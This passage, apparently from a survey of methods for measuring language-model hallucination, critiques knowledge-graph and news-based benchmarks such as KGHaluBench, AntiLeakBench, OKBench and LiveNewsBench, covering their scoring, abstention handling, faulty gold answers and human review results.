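If a model abstains on 30 of 150 questions and fails the entity check on 24 of the 120 it attempts, its breadth rate is 20%. The other 96 replies should contain 288 facts, and if 72 of these are wrong or missing, the depth rate is 25%. Breadth is therefore a hallucination rate per attempted question, while depth is a rate per requested fact, counting only entities the model recognised.

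Robertson and colleagues put ten runs of 150 questions to each of 25 models, all from 2025 or earlier and by now superseded. A selection:

| Model | Abstentions | Breadth rate | Depth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.2% | 43.6% | 52.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.5% | 60.2% | 51.7% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 55.9% | 49.6% | 52.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 23.7% | 30.5% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 37.9% | 10.9% | 27.5% |
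| GPT-4.1 | 0.3% | 10.8% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.7% | 7.7% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5 | 10.1% | 8.2% | 23.9% |

The average breadth rate was 54.75% for the small models (8 to 32 billion parameters) and 11.91% for the large proprietary ones, a drop of nearly four fifths. The depth rate fell by about half, from about 51.5% to 27% (24.59 percentage points). Robertson and colleagues conclude that large models are good at working out what a question is about but still struggle to retain precise details. Around 40% of the stronger models' replies had exactly one of the three facts wrong or missing, which is hard for a reader to notice because the rest of the reply looks sound.

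The depth comparison probably understates how much the large models improved. Llama-3.1-8B passed the entity check on only 38.8% of the questions, presumably those about the best-known entities, whereas GPT-5 passed it on about 83%. GPT-5's depth rate therefore covers many questions that the smaller model never reached.

The depth rate also counts omissions. A model that writes 200 accurate words about Robin Williams but omits his children is scored as getting one fact out of three wrong, although it invented nothing. The depth rate therefore overestimates how often models invent details, and the published results don't show by how much.

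Because models can abstain, it also matters here whether the hallucination rate is calculated over all questions or only attempted ones. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B passed the entity check equally often, but Llama declined to answer far more of the questions it would otherwise have got wrong. Its entity-level hallucination rate over all questions was 30.0%, about half of Gemma's 58.7%. Over attempted questions, the rates were 43.6% for Llama and 60.2% for Gemma.

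### One point for abstaining

Besides the two hallucination rates, KGHaluBench has an accuracy score adjusted for the estimated difficulty of the questions. Each correct fact earns one point, up to three per question. An abstention also earns one point, because Robertson and colleagues want to give partial credit for admitting ignorance.

A model that declined every question would score about 33%, which is higher than the scores of six of the 25 models. GPT-oss-20B scored 29.5%, and nearly two thirds of that came from abstentions. It is defensible to rank a model that always abstains above one that is wrong most of the time, but the score will mislead readers who treat it as a measure of knowledge.

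The scheme also rewards some guessing. It deducts no points for wrong facts, so a model scores higher on average by answering than by abstaining whenever its expected number of correct facts, out of three, is above one. A reply with two correct facts and one invention scores twice as much as an abstention. To discourage such replies, the designers would have to distinguish wrong facts from missing ones and deduct points for the wrong ones. The point for abstaining doesn't directly affect either hallucination rate, so the two rates are better figures to compare, together with the share of abstentions.

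### Questions that join several facts

A KGHaluBench question covers three separate facts about one entity. Questions in Dynamic-KGQA (Dammu, Naidu and Shah, 2025) follow a chain of facts. For example, working out which company made the game in which John McClane appears requires identifying the game first.

The procedure starts from a short Wikipedia text. A program looks up the text's entities in YAGO 4.5, a tidier knowledge graph derived from Wikidata, and adds all their direct neighbours. It then looks for the smallest set of triples that connects the original entities and keeps the largest connected piece. This leaves a small graph about one topic. A language model receives the graph's triples in shuffled order and writes a question, an answer and the path of triples that leads from one to the other. A program verifies that every triple on the path exists, and three language models from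 different companies must all approve the result.

Shuffling the triples produces new questions from the same small graph. When Dammu and colleagues generated three versions of 2,000 questions each, any two versions shared 8 to 15 identical question-answer pairs, and about 16% were paraphrases. They report that fewer than 0.01% were identical, but their counts give 0.4% to 0.75%. The mix of topics stayed the same between runs, but this is only weak evidence that the difficulty did too.

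Models scored much lower on Dynamic-KGQA than on most older sets. GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, got 27.4% right, compared with 62.2% on WebQSP, a widely used set from 2016. Dammu and colleagues suggest that scores were lower because their questions were too new to have leaked. Another explanation is that many of the gold answers were wrong. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) checked 60 of the question-answer pairs by hand and judged only 45% correct. With so small a sample, the true share could be 13 points higher or lower, but even 58% would be far too low for measuring hallucination.

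The path check can't prevent this, because it shows that an answer fits the question but not that it is the only one. For example, one question was which American actress is known for a film in which she also starred. The gold answer is Lindsay Lohan, but Barbra Streisand is also correct.

Unlike encyclopaedia text, a knowledge graph can be queried to check whether a question has other correct answers. In a generator by Zhang and colleagues, the language model writes a database query along with each question. A program runs the query on Wikidata and accepts the question only if the results match the full set of gold answers, so it would catch a question about one actress that also fits another. Zhang and colleagues inspected 300 of their questions and found 96% accurate.

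### Testing a whole graph, or only its weak spots

GraphEval tests a model on every triple in a large knowledge graph. A program turns each triple into a true statement and creates false statements by replacing an entity or relation with a random one. The model must answer "true", "false" or "don't know" for each statement.

Having the model reply to this many questions is impractical. On the hardware that Liu and colleagues used, Llama-2-70B wrote about 0.09 replies per second, so 16.9 million true statements alone would take about six years. They instead trained a small judge to predict from the model's internal activations whether it would answer correctly, answer wrongly or say "I don't know". They collected the model's real answers to 4,000 statements, half true and half false, and trained the judge on 70% of them. The judge handles about 118 statements per second, so it could process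 the same 16.9 million in under two days.

GraphEval tests a model on the entire DBpedia graph, so its score doesn't have to estimate the model's knowledge of a larger set of DBpedia facts. Even if contamination had led a model to memorise all the answers, the model would actually know everything in DBpedia.

The method has considerable drawbacks, though. The judge needs access to the model's internal activations, which rules out models that developers offer only through an online service. It also predicts answers that the model never gave. The predictions for Llama-2-70B are even less direct, because they used activations from the 7-billion-parameter version to save computing time. Recognising a true statement is also easier than producing the fact unprompted, so a low error rate on GraphEval doesn't imply a low hallucination rate in ordinary use. Llama-2-70B answered "I don't know" to 3,536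 of the 4,000 sample statements.

KGLens has the opposite aim of finding the facts a model gets wrong without asking about all of them. It attaches an estimated probability of error to each triple, in the form of a Beta distribution, which describes both the estimate and how uncertain it is. The distribution has two parameters, which start at 1 and grow with the number of failures and successes:

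- expected error probability = (1 + failures) ÷ (2 + failures + successes)

For an untested fact, the estimated chance that the model will answer wrongly is 50%. One wrong answer raises it to 67%, and one right answer lowers it to 33%. Results also count towards neighbouring facts, on the assumption that a model ignorant of one fact about a basketball team is probably ignorant of others. In each round, the program draws a random value from each fact's probability distribution and asks about the 64 facts with the highest values. It often selects facts that the model has got wrong before, but it can also select ones that have barely been tested. In a simulation, this method matched the accuracy of four and a half passes through the whole graph using 65% of the computation.

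This method works well for finding weaknesses but poorly for estimating a hallucination rate, because the program deliberately picks facts that the model is likely to miss, and picks different ones for each model. Zheng and colleagues report the share of examined facts that a model got right more than half the time. But in 60 rounds of 64 questions, a model sees at most 3,840 of the 7,844 facts in their graph about countries, and the way those facts are selected means they are not a fair sample. Zheng and colleagues also count refusals as failures, so readers cannot calculate from the scores how often a model is wrong when it attempts an answer.

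### How good a source Wikidata is

A knowledge graph can supply a practically unlimited number of questions. An entity with 20 usable relations allows 1,140 different sets of three, so KGHaluBench could reuse the same entity many times without repeating a set. The answers are names, dates and numbers with a known type, and results are easy to break down by relation, country or year.

Accuracy is harder to measure. Wikidata has rules about which relations suit which entities, but counting violations doesn't give a reliable error rate because the rules themselves can be wrong. *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (2021), whose counts are now five years old, found that all 64 subjects of the relation "towards" broke a rule requiring them to be transport stops, because the rule was too narrow. The study also counted more than 2.5 million deprecated statements about infrared sources alone, a type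 of astronomical object. Editors deprecate statements that are wrong or superseded but leave them in the database, so a question generator has to filter them out.

Zhang and colleagues found a more encouraging 96% for their own questions, but they started from topics that Wikipedia editors had listed as vital, and obscure entries get less attention. Across 16 existing question sets built from various graphs, they judged an average of only 57% of the sampled pairs correct. Many of those errors come from age or careless construction. For example, WebQSP was built from a graph that shut down in 2015, and its gold answer to "Who is the president of Peru now?" is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016.

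A knowledge graph that is kept up to date makes outdated answers easy to replace, but someone still has to replace them. GTSQA stores a database query with each question so that a program can fetch the current answer, yet its facts come from a 2015 copy of Wikidata. An up-to-date graph also contains facts from after a model's training cutoff. These can raise KGHaluBench's depth rate because the benchmark has no step that removes them.

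Coverage is also uneven, and Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that Wikidata under-represents non-English entities and marginalised topics. Favouring rare types doesn't help much, since a rare type can still consist mostly of Western examples. The procedure also skips entities that lack a Wikipedia description or popularity figures, so fewer than the 118 million entities are actually available. KGLens goes further and deliberately drops entities that have no alias or appear in few languages. This removes clutter, but the remaining questions concern things that models know unusually well.

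The last weakness is that people rarely ask the kinds of questions generated from knowledge graphs. Few users would request a 200-word overview of an album that must include its record label, and even fewer would ask a question like this one from KGLens: "Is the left the driving side in Tonga (also known as TO)?" A model's error rate on these requests may differ from its error rate on what users type.

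Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, object to fixed questions because they can reveal only the knowledge that a test's designers thought to ask about. Their benchmark, BeQu, asks a model to state what it knows about an entity as triples, and a judge checks each triple against Wikipedia and up to 20 web documents. The model therefore chooses which relations to cover, instead of the designers. The judge found support for 82.7% of GPT-5 Nano's triples, but the model covered only 8.9% of the reference facts. The figures for Gemini 3 Flash were 39.3% and 34.9%. As with LongWiki, a true statement can count as unsupported because the documents may not contain it. In a sample of 100 entities, the 20 documents held only 55% of the information found in 50 documents.

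## Generating questions from recent documents and changed facts

The generators described so far mostly produce new questions about old facts. Some test designers instead ask about facts from after a model's training cutoff, taken from the day's news or recently edited encyclopaedia entries. Such questions are very hard to leak, but wrong answers to them are harder to interpret.

### Weekly quizzes and updated answers

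RealTime QA (Kasai and colleagues, 2022) takes its questions from quizzes that news outlets such as CNN and *The Week* publish. Each batch has new questions and answers, but *OKBENCH* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that there are only about 30 questions a week. With so few, a model that would get 80% right in the long run could easily score anywhere between 66% and 94% in a given week.

FreshQA, by Vu and colleagues, keeps the same questions and updates their answers. The team and some freelancers wrote about 600 questions, some of which rest on a false premise, and people regularly check whether the gold answers are still correct.

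Updating the answer key only helps if the answers change often, and many of FreshQA's answers change slowly or predictably. In *LIVENEWSBENCH*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) tested several models from 2025 on FreshQA without internet access. The models got 55% to 74% of the questions right, and 34% to 47% of the 154 questions whose answers change fastest. On newly written questions about recent news, they got only 10% to 21.5% right. The experiment doesn't show whether the models had learned FreshQA's questions or just the facts behind them, but either way, many of the questions were no longer about facts from after the models' training cutoffs.

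### Finding facts that have changed

Both early designs depend on people to notice that something has changed. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024) criticize RealTime QA for having barely been updated recently. Their benchmark, *AntiLeakBench*, uses a program to find changes in Wikidata, where many claims have start and end dates. The program collects all claims with the same subject and relation, such as the teams Lionel Messi has played for, and sorts them by start date. A fact has changed if a new claim begins after the model's knowledge cutoff and has a different object from the old one. For a model with a September 2022 cutoff, Messi's 2023 move from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami counts as a change. A player's return to the club he had left would not count, because the object would be the same.

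To find a text that states the new fact, the program then searches the revision history of Messi's Wikipedia page for a version from after the move. It accepts the version if the summary names both the player and the new club. A template provides the question ("What sports team is Lionel Andrés Messi a member of?"), and Wikidata provides the gold answer and its aliases. Harder questions chain several claims, for instance by asking who coaches Messi's team.

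A multiple-choice version has four options: the new answer, the old answer, "Unknown" and an unrelated answer from another question. For the question about Messi, the unrelated option was "Prime Minister of Romania".

A question with a date can still have several right answers if a person holds two positions at once. One sample question asks which team the goalkeeper Keiren Westwood is a member of. The gold answer is Queens Park Rangers, but according to the accompanying article he also plays for the Republic of Ireland.

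AntiLeakBench gives the model the Wikipedia article along with the question, so it tests reading more than recall. Most of the twelve models tested, all now obsolete, still did worse on facts from after their training cutoff. As the questions covered later periods, Mistral Nemo's share of correct choices fell from 91.0% to 85.5%, and its share of outdated choices rose from 6.4% to 13.3%.

Wu and colleagues attribute the better scores before the cutoff to contamination. But the program had only just written the questions, so they can't have leaked. It seems more likely that the models had learned the older facts through ordinary training, so their memory agreed with articles from before the cutoff and contradicted later ones.

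#### Comparing two copies of Wikipedia

Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, look for changes in the text of Wikipedia instead. A program compares two monthly copies of each article, sentence by sentence, using the kind of algorithm that programmers use to compare versions of code. Five such comparisons, covering June to November 2024, found about 3.7 million changed sentences. Most edits don't change a fact, so the candidates pass through three filters:

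1. Simple rules discard changed pronouns, corrected spellings, common substitutions such as "United States" for "USA", and edits that only add or only delete text. About 943,000 sentence pairs remain.
2. A small language model reads each pair with the deleted words struck through and the new words underlined, and decides whether the fact has changed. People had labelled about 2,000 pairs to train it. About 134,000 pairs remain.
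3. Llama-3.1-70B writes a question to which the two sentences give different answers, and stores both answers. It then reviews its own work and gets up to three attempts at rewriting a poor question. About 101,000 pairs remain, less than 3% of the original number.

Of these, 96,124 became new questions. The other 5,129 were further changes to facts that already had a question. For these, the program keeps the question, adds the new answer and moves the previous one to a list of outdated answers. By November 2024, 66 questions had five outdated answers each.

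The rules discard pure additions, so HoH finds facts that replaced other facts but misses most entirely new ones. It may also include some old facts, because two versions of a sentence often don't show whether the world changed or an editor corrected a mistake, such as a wrong date of birth.

### OKBench: a day's news for $4.21

OKBench can produce a new question set at any time from the previous 24 hours of news. A program collects articles from 29 outlets, including Reuters, Al Jazeera and *PC Gamer*. GPT-4.1 then writes five multiple-choice questions about each article. Each question has four options, and at least one wrong option must closely resemble the right answer. The prompt requires explicit dates and facts that a reader couldn't know without the article, so a typical question begins "As of February 26, 2025". In a second pass, GPT-4.1 discards questions that mention "the article",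 leave the date unclear or refer vaguely to "the official" or "the incident".

A run yields about 2,000 questions. On 22 March 2025, GPT-4.1 wrote 2,350 questions for $2.48 and checked them for $1.73, a total of $4.21, or about a fifth of a cent per question. Each set gets an identifying signature so that other teams can test their models on the same questions.

Li and colleagues put the March set to 26 models, first with the question and options alone and then with the source article added. A selection of the results, all from models that newer ones have since replaced:

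| Model | Correct without the article | Correct with the article |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.6% | 55.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 31.1% | 59.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.9% | 94.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 54.0% | 96.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 57.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 96.6% |

When given the article, nearly every model above about three billion parameters scored over 90%. In a third condition, the models received whatever a search program found in the day's news. Llama-3.1-8B got 93.5% right with the three best matches from BM25, which looks for shared words. With two neural methods, which match texts by meaning, it got 86.1% and 77.7%. Li and colleagues think that names and specific phrases in news stories favour word matching. The way the questions were made probably favoured it too, since the generator wrote each one from the article that the search program had to find.

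When the pool of articles grew from one day's news to ten days' worth, accuracy fell to 91.2% with BM25 and to 68.6% with the weaker neural method. A system can therefore lose 25 points or more because of its search component alone.

The scores without the article are surprisingly high for questions about that day's news. Random guessing would give 25%. If a model knew some of the answers and guessed blindly among four options for the rest, the share it knew would be:

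- share known = (accuracy − 25%) ÷ 75%

By this formula, GPT-4o's knowledge covered 47% of the answers. Its training data can't have included news from March 2025, but many of the stories had been running for months, and a model trained on earlier coverage can often rule out some of the options. News articles also contain old facts. One sample question is about the year Pope Francis had part of a lung removed (1957). Human reviewers also found many questions that weren't fresh.

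### What a wrong answer means without search

Without a search tool, a model's accuracy on post-cutoff facts mostly reflects how recent its training data is, plus some luck and inference. A newer model will do better than an older one on the same set even if it is no better at declining questions it can't answer. The test can still show how often a model answers a question it should decline.

HoH has figures for this. Ouyang and colleagues ran three models on questions from their set without giving them any documents. The judge marked each reply as correct, wrong or an expression of uncertainty, from which both hallucination rates follow by arithmetic:

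| Model | Abstentions | Correct | Wrong per question | Wrong per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.0% | 9.4% | 28.6% | 75.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.8% | 4.1% | 15.1% | 78.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 76.3% |

The error rate per attempt barely differs between the models, because models that attempt questions like these are usually wrong. The error rate per question differs by a factor of 13, almost entirely because some models attempted an answer more often than others. Llama-3.1-70B gave the most correct answers and the most wrong ones, so a ranking by accuracy would put it first even though it was the most likely of the three to mislead a user.

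A model can abstain often without recognising which facts are too new for it. When Bang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B about old facts from Wikipedia, it declined 83.1% of the questions, slightly more than in HoH. It seems to have abstained about as often whether or not its training data could have contained the answer. Qwen2.5-7B declined only 13.9% of the older questions but 97.2% of those in HoH. The instructions may explain much of this difference, because HoH's short-answer prompt includes an instruction to reply "Unsure" when uncertain. To measure whether a model can tell old facts from new ones, a designer would have to ask about both under the same instructions and compare the abstention rates.

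#### Outdated answers and invented ones

Under Bang and colleagues' definition, a model makes a factual error if it still names Messi's old club, and hallucinates if it names a club he never played for. AntiLeakBench and HoH both store the old answer alongside the new one, so a judge could separate these cases by comparing each wrong reply with both answers. AntiLeakBench reports how often models choose the outdated option, but HoH counts outdated and invented answers together. The published results therefore don't show how much of Llama-3.1-70B's 28.6% was hallucination in the narrower sense.

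The same answer can also change category when the user supplies a document. AntiLeakBench gives the model the new article, so an answer of "Paris Saint-Germain" contradicts that article and is an intrinsic hallucination. Without the article, it would be only a factual error. The outdated choices that Mistral Nemo made after its cutoff are also intrinsic hallucinations, and they are better evidence of hallucination than most wrong answers about recent news.

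#### What multiple choice hides

OKBench's main results come from multiple-choice questions. The prompt asks for "the most accurate answer" and there is no "I don't know" option, so a model that doesn't know the answer can't give the most honest reply. A model that knew none of the answers and guessed every time would have a hallucination rate of 75% rather than 100%, because a quarter of its guesses would be right.

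Some models may have declined to answer anyway. Without the article, Llama-3.1-8B scored 12 points lower than Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model from the same family. It may have refused more often or given more wrong answers. The accuracy figures don't distinguish between the two, so they can't be used to calculate a hallucination rate per attempted answer.

OKBench can also produce questions without options, which would remove the lucky guesses, but a model can still get these right by inference. LiveNewsBench asks for short written answers, and one question asked which US agency had attacked a Venezuelan dock allegedly used by drug smugglers. Several models correctly named the CIA without access to the news, presumably because of the agency's history of covert operations abroad. Whether they should get credit is debatable, because a model that makes such guesses without saying so will also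 make wrong ones.

### LiveNewsBench: questions that need several searches

A model that can search the web can look up facts from after its training cutoff, so abstaining is not always the best reply. A wrong answer can come from a bad search query, a poor search engine, a misread page or the model making something up. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan designed LiveNewsBench for this setting, mainly to measure how well models search.

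The procedure starts from Wikipedia's archive of current events. For each event, a program collects articles from about 100 approved news outlets, published between 3 days before the event and 11 days after it. GPT-5.1 reads these articles, 5.3 per event on average, and writes a question that requires information from more than one of them. The answer must be a short fact that won't change later and that nobody could have known before January 2025. GPT-5.1 then answers its own question from the articles, and the program keeps the question only if this answer matches the original one. A further check tests whether the question follows the guidelines.

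The first release has more than 600 training questions about events from May to September 2025, 170 validation questions about events in October, and 340 test questions about events in November and December. A person approved 200 of the test questions. The release cost about $700, or some 60 cents per question, more than 300 times OKBench's cost per question. The designers plan to replace the questions every quarter.

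In the standard test, a model may make five searches and open five pages per question. The scores below are for the 200 approved questions and for models that have since been superseded:

| Model | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10.0% | 84.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5% | 60.5% |
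| Kimi K2 Thinking | 14.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.0% | 27.0% |

The two models that did best without search ranked third and fourth among these six with it. Kimi K2 Thinking failed to write its search commands in the required format in 44% of cases, compared with 0.5% for the best models. These formatting errors don't show whether Kimi makes up facts, so subtracting its accuracy from 100% would not give its hallucination rate.

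The choice of search software mattered just as much. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 74% to 90% when it used OpenAI's own search service, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 82% to 40% when it used Anthropic's. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan could only speculate about why, since neither company reveals much about how its service works.

They also varied the number of searches allowed, and every model they tested did better with seven than with one. They take this as evidence that the questions require several steps. But between five and seven searches, Claude's score fell from 82% to 67% and GPT-4.1's from 72.5% to 66.5%. Some of the improvement from one search to seven also occurred because open models such as DeepSeek V3.2 often exceeded the one-search limit and failed the question for that reason.

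#### Old pages in the search results

A search tool can also return the outdated answers it was supposed to replace. HoH includes a mock search engine that holds both current and old versions of Wikipedia pages. Even with a setting that favours recent pages, an outdated document appeared among the first five results for about half the questions.

Ouyang and colleagues measured the effect of adding an outdated passage to the model's context. When they gave Llama-3.1-70B one passage with the current answer and two irrelevant passages, it got 4.3% of the questions wrong. Adding a passage with the outdated answer raised the rate to 14.6%, although they had dated every passage and told the model to prefer the latest information. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from 4.9% to 19.4%. The correct answer was available in both conditions, so the extra errors come from reading the passages rather than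 searching for them. The model copied these wrong answers from a real document rather than inventing them.

### Commercial chatbots on the day's news

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial chatbots with their own search tools. For 14 days in February 2026, the researchers collected the top 15 articles each day from six regional services of BBC News: US and Canada, Arabic, Afrique (in French), Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 five-option questions a day for each service, in that service's language. The wrong options included figures close to the correct one and statements attributed to the wrong person.

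Six chatbots answered all 2,100 questions in parallel, usually within a day of publication. Of the 12,600 answers, 88.1% were correct. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest at 95.6%, followed by Grok 4 (95.0%), Gemini 3 Pro (93.7%), Claude 4.5 Sonnet (90.4%), GPT-5 (85.0%) and the older GPT-4o mini (69.0%). Gemini 3 Flash also generated the questions, so its 0.6-point lead over Grok 4 is weak evidence that it is more accurate.

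The best systems with a search tool scored about 60% on RealTime QA in 2022 and in the low 80s by 2024. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but performance did improve.

In a one-day trial in April, the chatbots got 86.9% of questions right when they could choose from a list of options and about 71% when they had to write the answer themselves. The chatbots ranked in the same order in both formats. With search turned off, they still chose the right option for 51% to 61% of the US and Canada questions, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing.

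A model's score depends heavily on the design of the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 90% of the BBC questions correctly with its own search tool, but only 40% of the LiveNewsBench questions with Anthropic's search service. The BBC questions are multiple-choice and ask about a detail from one article, while LiveNewsBench requires the model to combine several articles and write the answer. The search settings may also have differed.

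#### Why the answers were wrong

Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers into eight types by majority vote:

| Type of error | Share |
|---|---|
| Found nothing relevant or too little | 38.8% |
| Found another source with different details | 32.7% |
| Gave a malformed answer | 9.2% |
| Overrode the evidence with its own reasoning | 8.2% |
| Attached a fact to the wrong person or thing | 4.5% |
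| Misread the right source | 3.3% |
| Confused dates or used outdated information | 1.8% |
| Dropped a qualifier such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

All three agreed on only 54.5% of the errors, so the shares for the less common types are rough. But the two most common types, both failures to find the right source, account for more than 70% of errors.

Suzgun and colleagues point out that the second type isn't hallucination in the usual sense, because the model faithfully reports what it found. Its answer may sometimes be true. For example, one article said the India-Bangladesh border was 2,500 miles long, so a chatbot that chose the usual figure of 4,096 kilometres (about 2,545 miles) was marked wrong.

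The last five types come closer to hallucination, because the model misreported or overrode evidence it had found. Together they make up 289 errors, or 2.3% of all answers. The largest type, in which a chatbot found nothing and guessed, is harder to classify because the format gave it no way to abstain. Counting all those guesses as hallucinations would raise the figure to 6.9%. The overall error rate of 11.9% is therefore a poor estimate of how often these chatbots hallucinated, and the true figure depends heavily on whether forced guesses count.

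#### The gap in Hindi

Accuracy was between 88.9% and 91.3% for five of the six services, but only 79.3% for Hindi. Every chatbot did worst on Hindi questions. They wrote fluent Hindi, so the problem doesn't seem to have been the language itself. They often found an English source on the same subject with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article said that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the chatbots answered with the 10% to 12% given in English sources. English Wikipedia was the most cited source for Hindi questions.

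Some of the gap has other causes. BBC Hindi publishes more local, transport and education stories, and the chatbots also did worse on these topics in other languages. The researchers also sent all their queries from servers in the United States, where a search engine may favour English pages, so a user in India might have got better results.

#### Questions with a false premise

The study's closest equivalent to a hallucination test is a smaller experiment with 100 altered questions per model. Gemini 3 Flash changed one detail in each question to make it false. For example, one question attributed the Center for Progressive Reform's 53% figure to the Heritage Foundation. In this experiment, the chatbots could also choose "Insufficient information to answer".

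Accuracy was between 88% and 96% on the normal questions, but with a false premise it fell to 70% for Grok 4, 46% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 19% for GPT-5. GPT-5 accepted the false premise in 64% of cases. Gemini 3 Pro, which noticed it most often, still accepted it in 20%.

The final choice doesn't always show whether a chatbot accepted a false premise. Claude pointed out the false premise in 78% of its replies but still often chose the wrong option, though a user who read the whole reply would have seen a warning. Grok detected only 59% of the false premises but chose the right option more often than any other model, apparently because its searches turned up the correct facts.

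## Checking generated questions, answers and grading

A language model can write thousands of questions in an afternoon, far more than the question set's developers can read. Some will be vague or out of date, and some will come with a wrong gold answer. Most of these faults make the tested models look worse than they are, because a correct reply counts as a hallucination when it doesn't match a faulty gold answer.

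A usable question has to meet four conditions:

- It makes sense to someone who hasn't seen the source.
- It has only one right answer.
- It gives a date if the answer can change.
- The source supports its gold answer.

Test designers have automatic checks for all four, mostly carried out by a language model. Each check misses some faults.

### Clear questions with one answer

When GPT-4.1 reviews the questions it has written for OKBench, it sees each question and its options but not the article, so it can judge little more than the wording. Human reviewers later rejected these four questions, which Li and colleagues give as examples:

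| What the question asks for | Problem |
|---|---|
| The date on which Pope Francis went into hospital, "as of March 22, 2025" | Ambiguous, and may rely on older information |
| George Foreman's date of birth | Relies on older information |
| The streaming service that carries *Severance* and was earlier known for *Ted Lasso*, "as of March 21, 2025" | Relies on older information |
| The number of HPV strains that the updated vaccines cover, "as of March 22, 2025" | Ambiguous, and may rely on older information |

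Three of the four questions contain an "as of" date, as the rules require, but the date doesn't help. The Pope had been in hospital more than once, and the question doesn't specify which admission. The question about Foreman is faulty only because OKBench is meant to cover new facts.

HalluLens has a stricter check: the generator must answer each question from the Wikipedia section it came from. This catches questions that the section doesn't answer, but not questions that have a different answer elsewhere. One sample question is who played flute on "Living in the Material World", which is both a George Harrison album and a song on it. The section makes clear which one is meant, but the tested model isn't given the section. If the two had different flautists, the judge could mark a correct reply wrong.

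A program can query a knowledge graph for other correct answers, but it will find only those that somebody has entered.

A missing date is easy to overlook when a question comes with a document. AntiLeakBench asks "What is the position held by Leo Docherty?" and supplies an article that lists him as the British armed forces minister since 26 March 2024. The question is clear with the article, but a model that received it a year later without the article could correctly name a newer post, and the judge would mark the answer wrong.

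### Checking the gold answer

The easiest way to check a gold answer is to have a model answer the question again from the same passage and discard the question if the two answers differ. LiveNewsBench does this with GPT-5.1, the model that wrote the questions. Zhang and colleagues considered using a different model but found that other models often failed to work out the right answer from the articles, so filtering on their answers would have removed many of the hardest questions.

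If GPT-5.1 misreads an article the same way twice, its answers agree and the question stays in. Using the same model also weakens the next step, in which GPT-5.1 checks whether the question follows the guidelines. The designers reworded the guidelines for this step to make the model less likely to repeat its earlier reasoning.

Even agreement among several models, which should be a better safeguard, can fail badly. Three models from different companies approved every question in Dynamic-KGQA, yet the hand check described earlier found only 45% of the sampled question-answer pairs correct.

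A program can also compare the gold answer with a second source. AntiLeakBench does this by requiring a Wikipedia summary that names both the subject and the answer from Wikidata. This test is weak because a summary that calls somebody a former Queens Park Rangers goalkeeper would also pass. The two sources also aren't independent. Wu and colleagues note that changes to Wikidata often follow changes to Wikipedia, so a mistake in one can easily end up in the other.

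### What human reviewers found

The designers of all these tests had people check a sample of the questions. The results are not directly comparable, because the reviewers were looking for different things:

| Test | What the reviewers checked | Sample | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluLens | Passage supports the gold answer | 250 | 97.2% |
| OKBench, first panel | Question is clear | 200 | 92% |
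| OKBench, first panel | Question is clear and fresh | 200 | 66% |
| OKBench, second panel | Reader of the article picks the gold answer | 100 | 100% |
| AntiLeakBench, one fact | Gold answer is right, given the article | 100 | 96.7% |
| AntiLeakBench, several facts | Gold answer is right, given the articles | 100 | 97.3% |
| LiveNewsBench, one of the designers | Question follows the guidelines and matches its source | about 235 | about 85% |
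| LiveNewsBench, outside researcher | Question follows the guidelines | 100 | 81% |

The 97.2% for HalluLens means that 243 of 250 gold answers were right. Two more were partly right. Bang and colleagues report that reviewers could not verify another "0.02%", which would be less than one answer. This is presumably a slip for 2%, or five answers, which would bring the total to 250. If so, the reviewers found no answer that was plainly wrong. With a sample of 250, the true share of faulty answers could be anywhere from 1.4% to 5.7%.

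OKBench's two panels each consisted of four doctoral students in computer science. Members of the first panel read 60 questions each, and their standards differed widely. One student called one question ambiguous and another called ten. Each student rejected between 4 and 26 questions as not fresh. Two students read each of 40 questions, but they never both called the same question ambiguous. The 92% is therefore an average over four students who judged clarity rather differently.

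Li and colleagues treat clarity as the main measure of quality because they think freshness is too hard to judge. One reviewer gave the example of a bill that goes before the Senate in May but gets no press coverage until a later vote, so its contents are public but hardly anyone has written about them. This is a fair point, but the 66% is still just as much of a problem for a test that is supposed to ask about the day's news.

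Each member of the second panel answered 25 questions, first by guessing without the article and then after reading it, and finally judged whether the article exactly supported the gold answer. The panel guessed right on 10 of the 100 questions and chose the gold answer on all 100 after reading the article, but judged only 88 of the gold answers to be exactly supported. All 12 objections came from one student, who later said that uncertainty about an article's date had led to overthinking. That explanation is plausible, because the same student had just chosen those 12 gold answers. Still, choosing the best of four options is easier than confirming that an article states something, and even a perfect score on 100 questions is compatible with an error rate of about 3%.

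Li and colleagues say the 10 correct guesses confirm that nobody could answer the questions from prior knowledge alone. But the students could choose "I do not know", and the models could answer far more without the articles than the students could. GPT-4o got 60% of OKBench's March questions right this way.

LiveNewsBench gives the best evidence of what automatic checks miss, because its reviewers saw only questions that had passed all of them. One of the designers accepted or rejected questions, without editing any, until 200 had been accepted, and rejected about 15% of those reviewed. An outside researcher then reviewed 100 of these decisions, rejected 19% of the questions and agreed with the designer in 92% of cases. Two people rejecting questions at random at those rates would agree about 72% of the time, so the reviewers seem to have recognised the same faults.

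### Faithful answers from faulty sources

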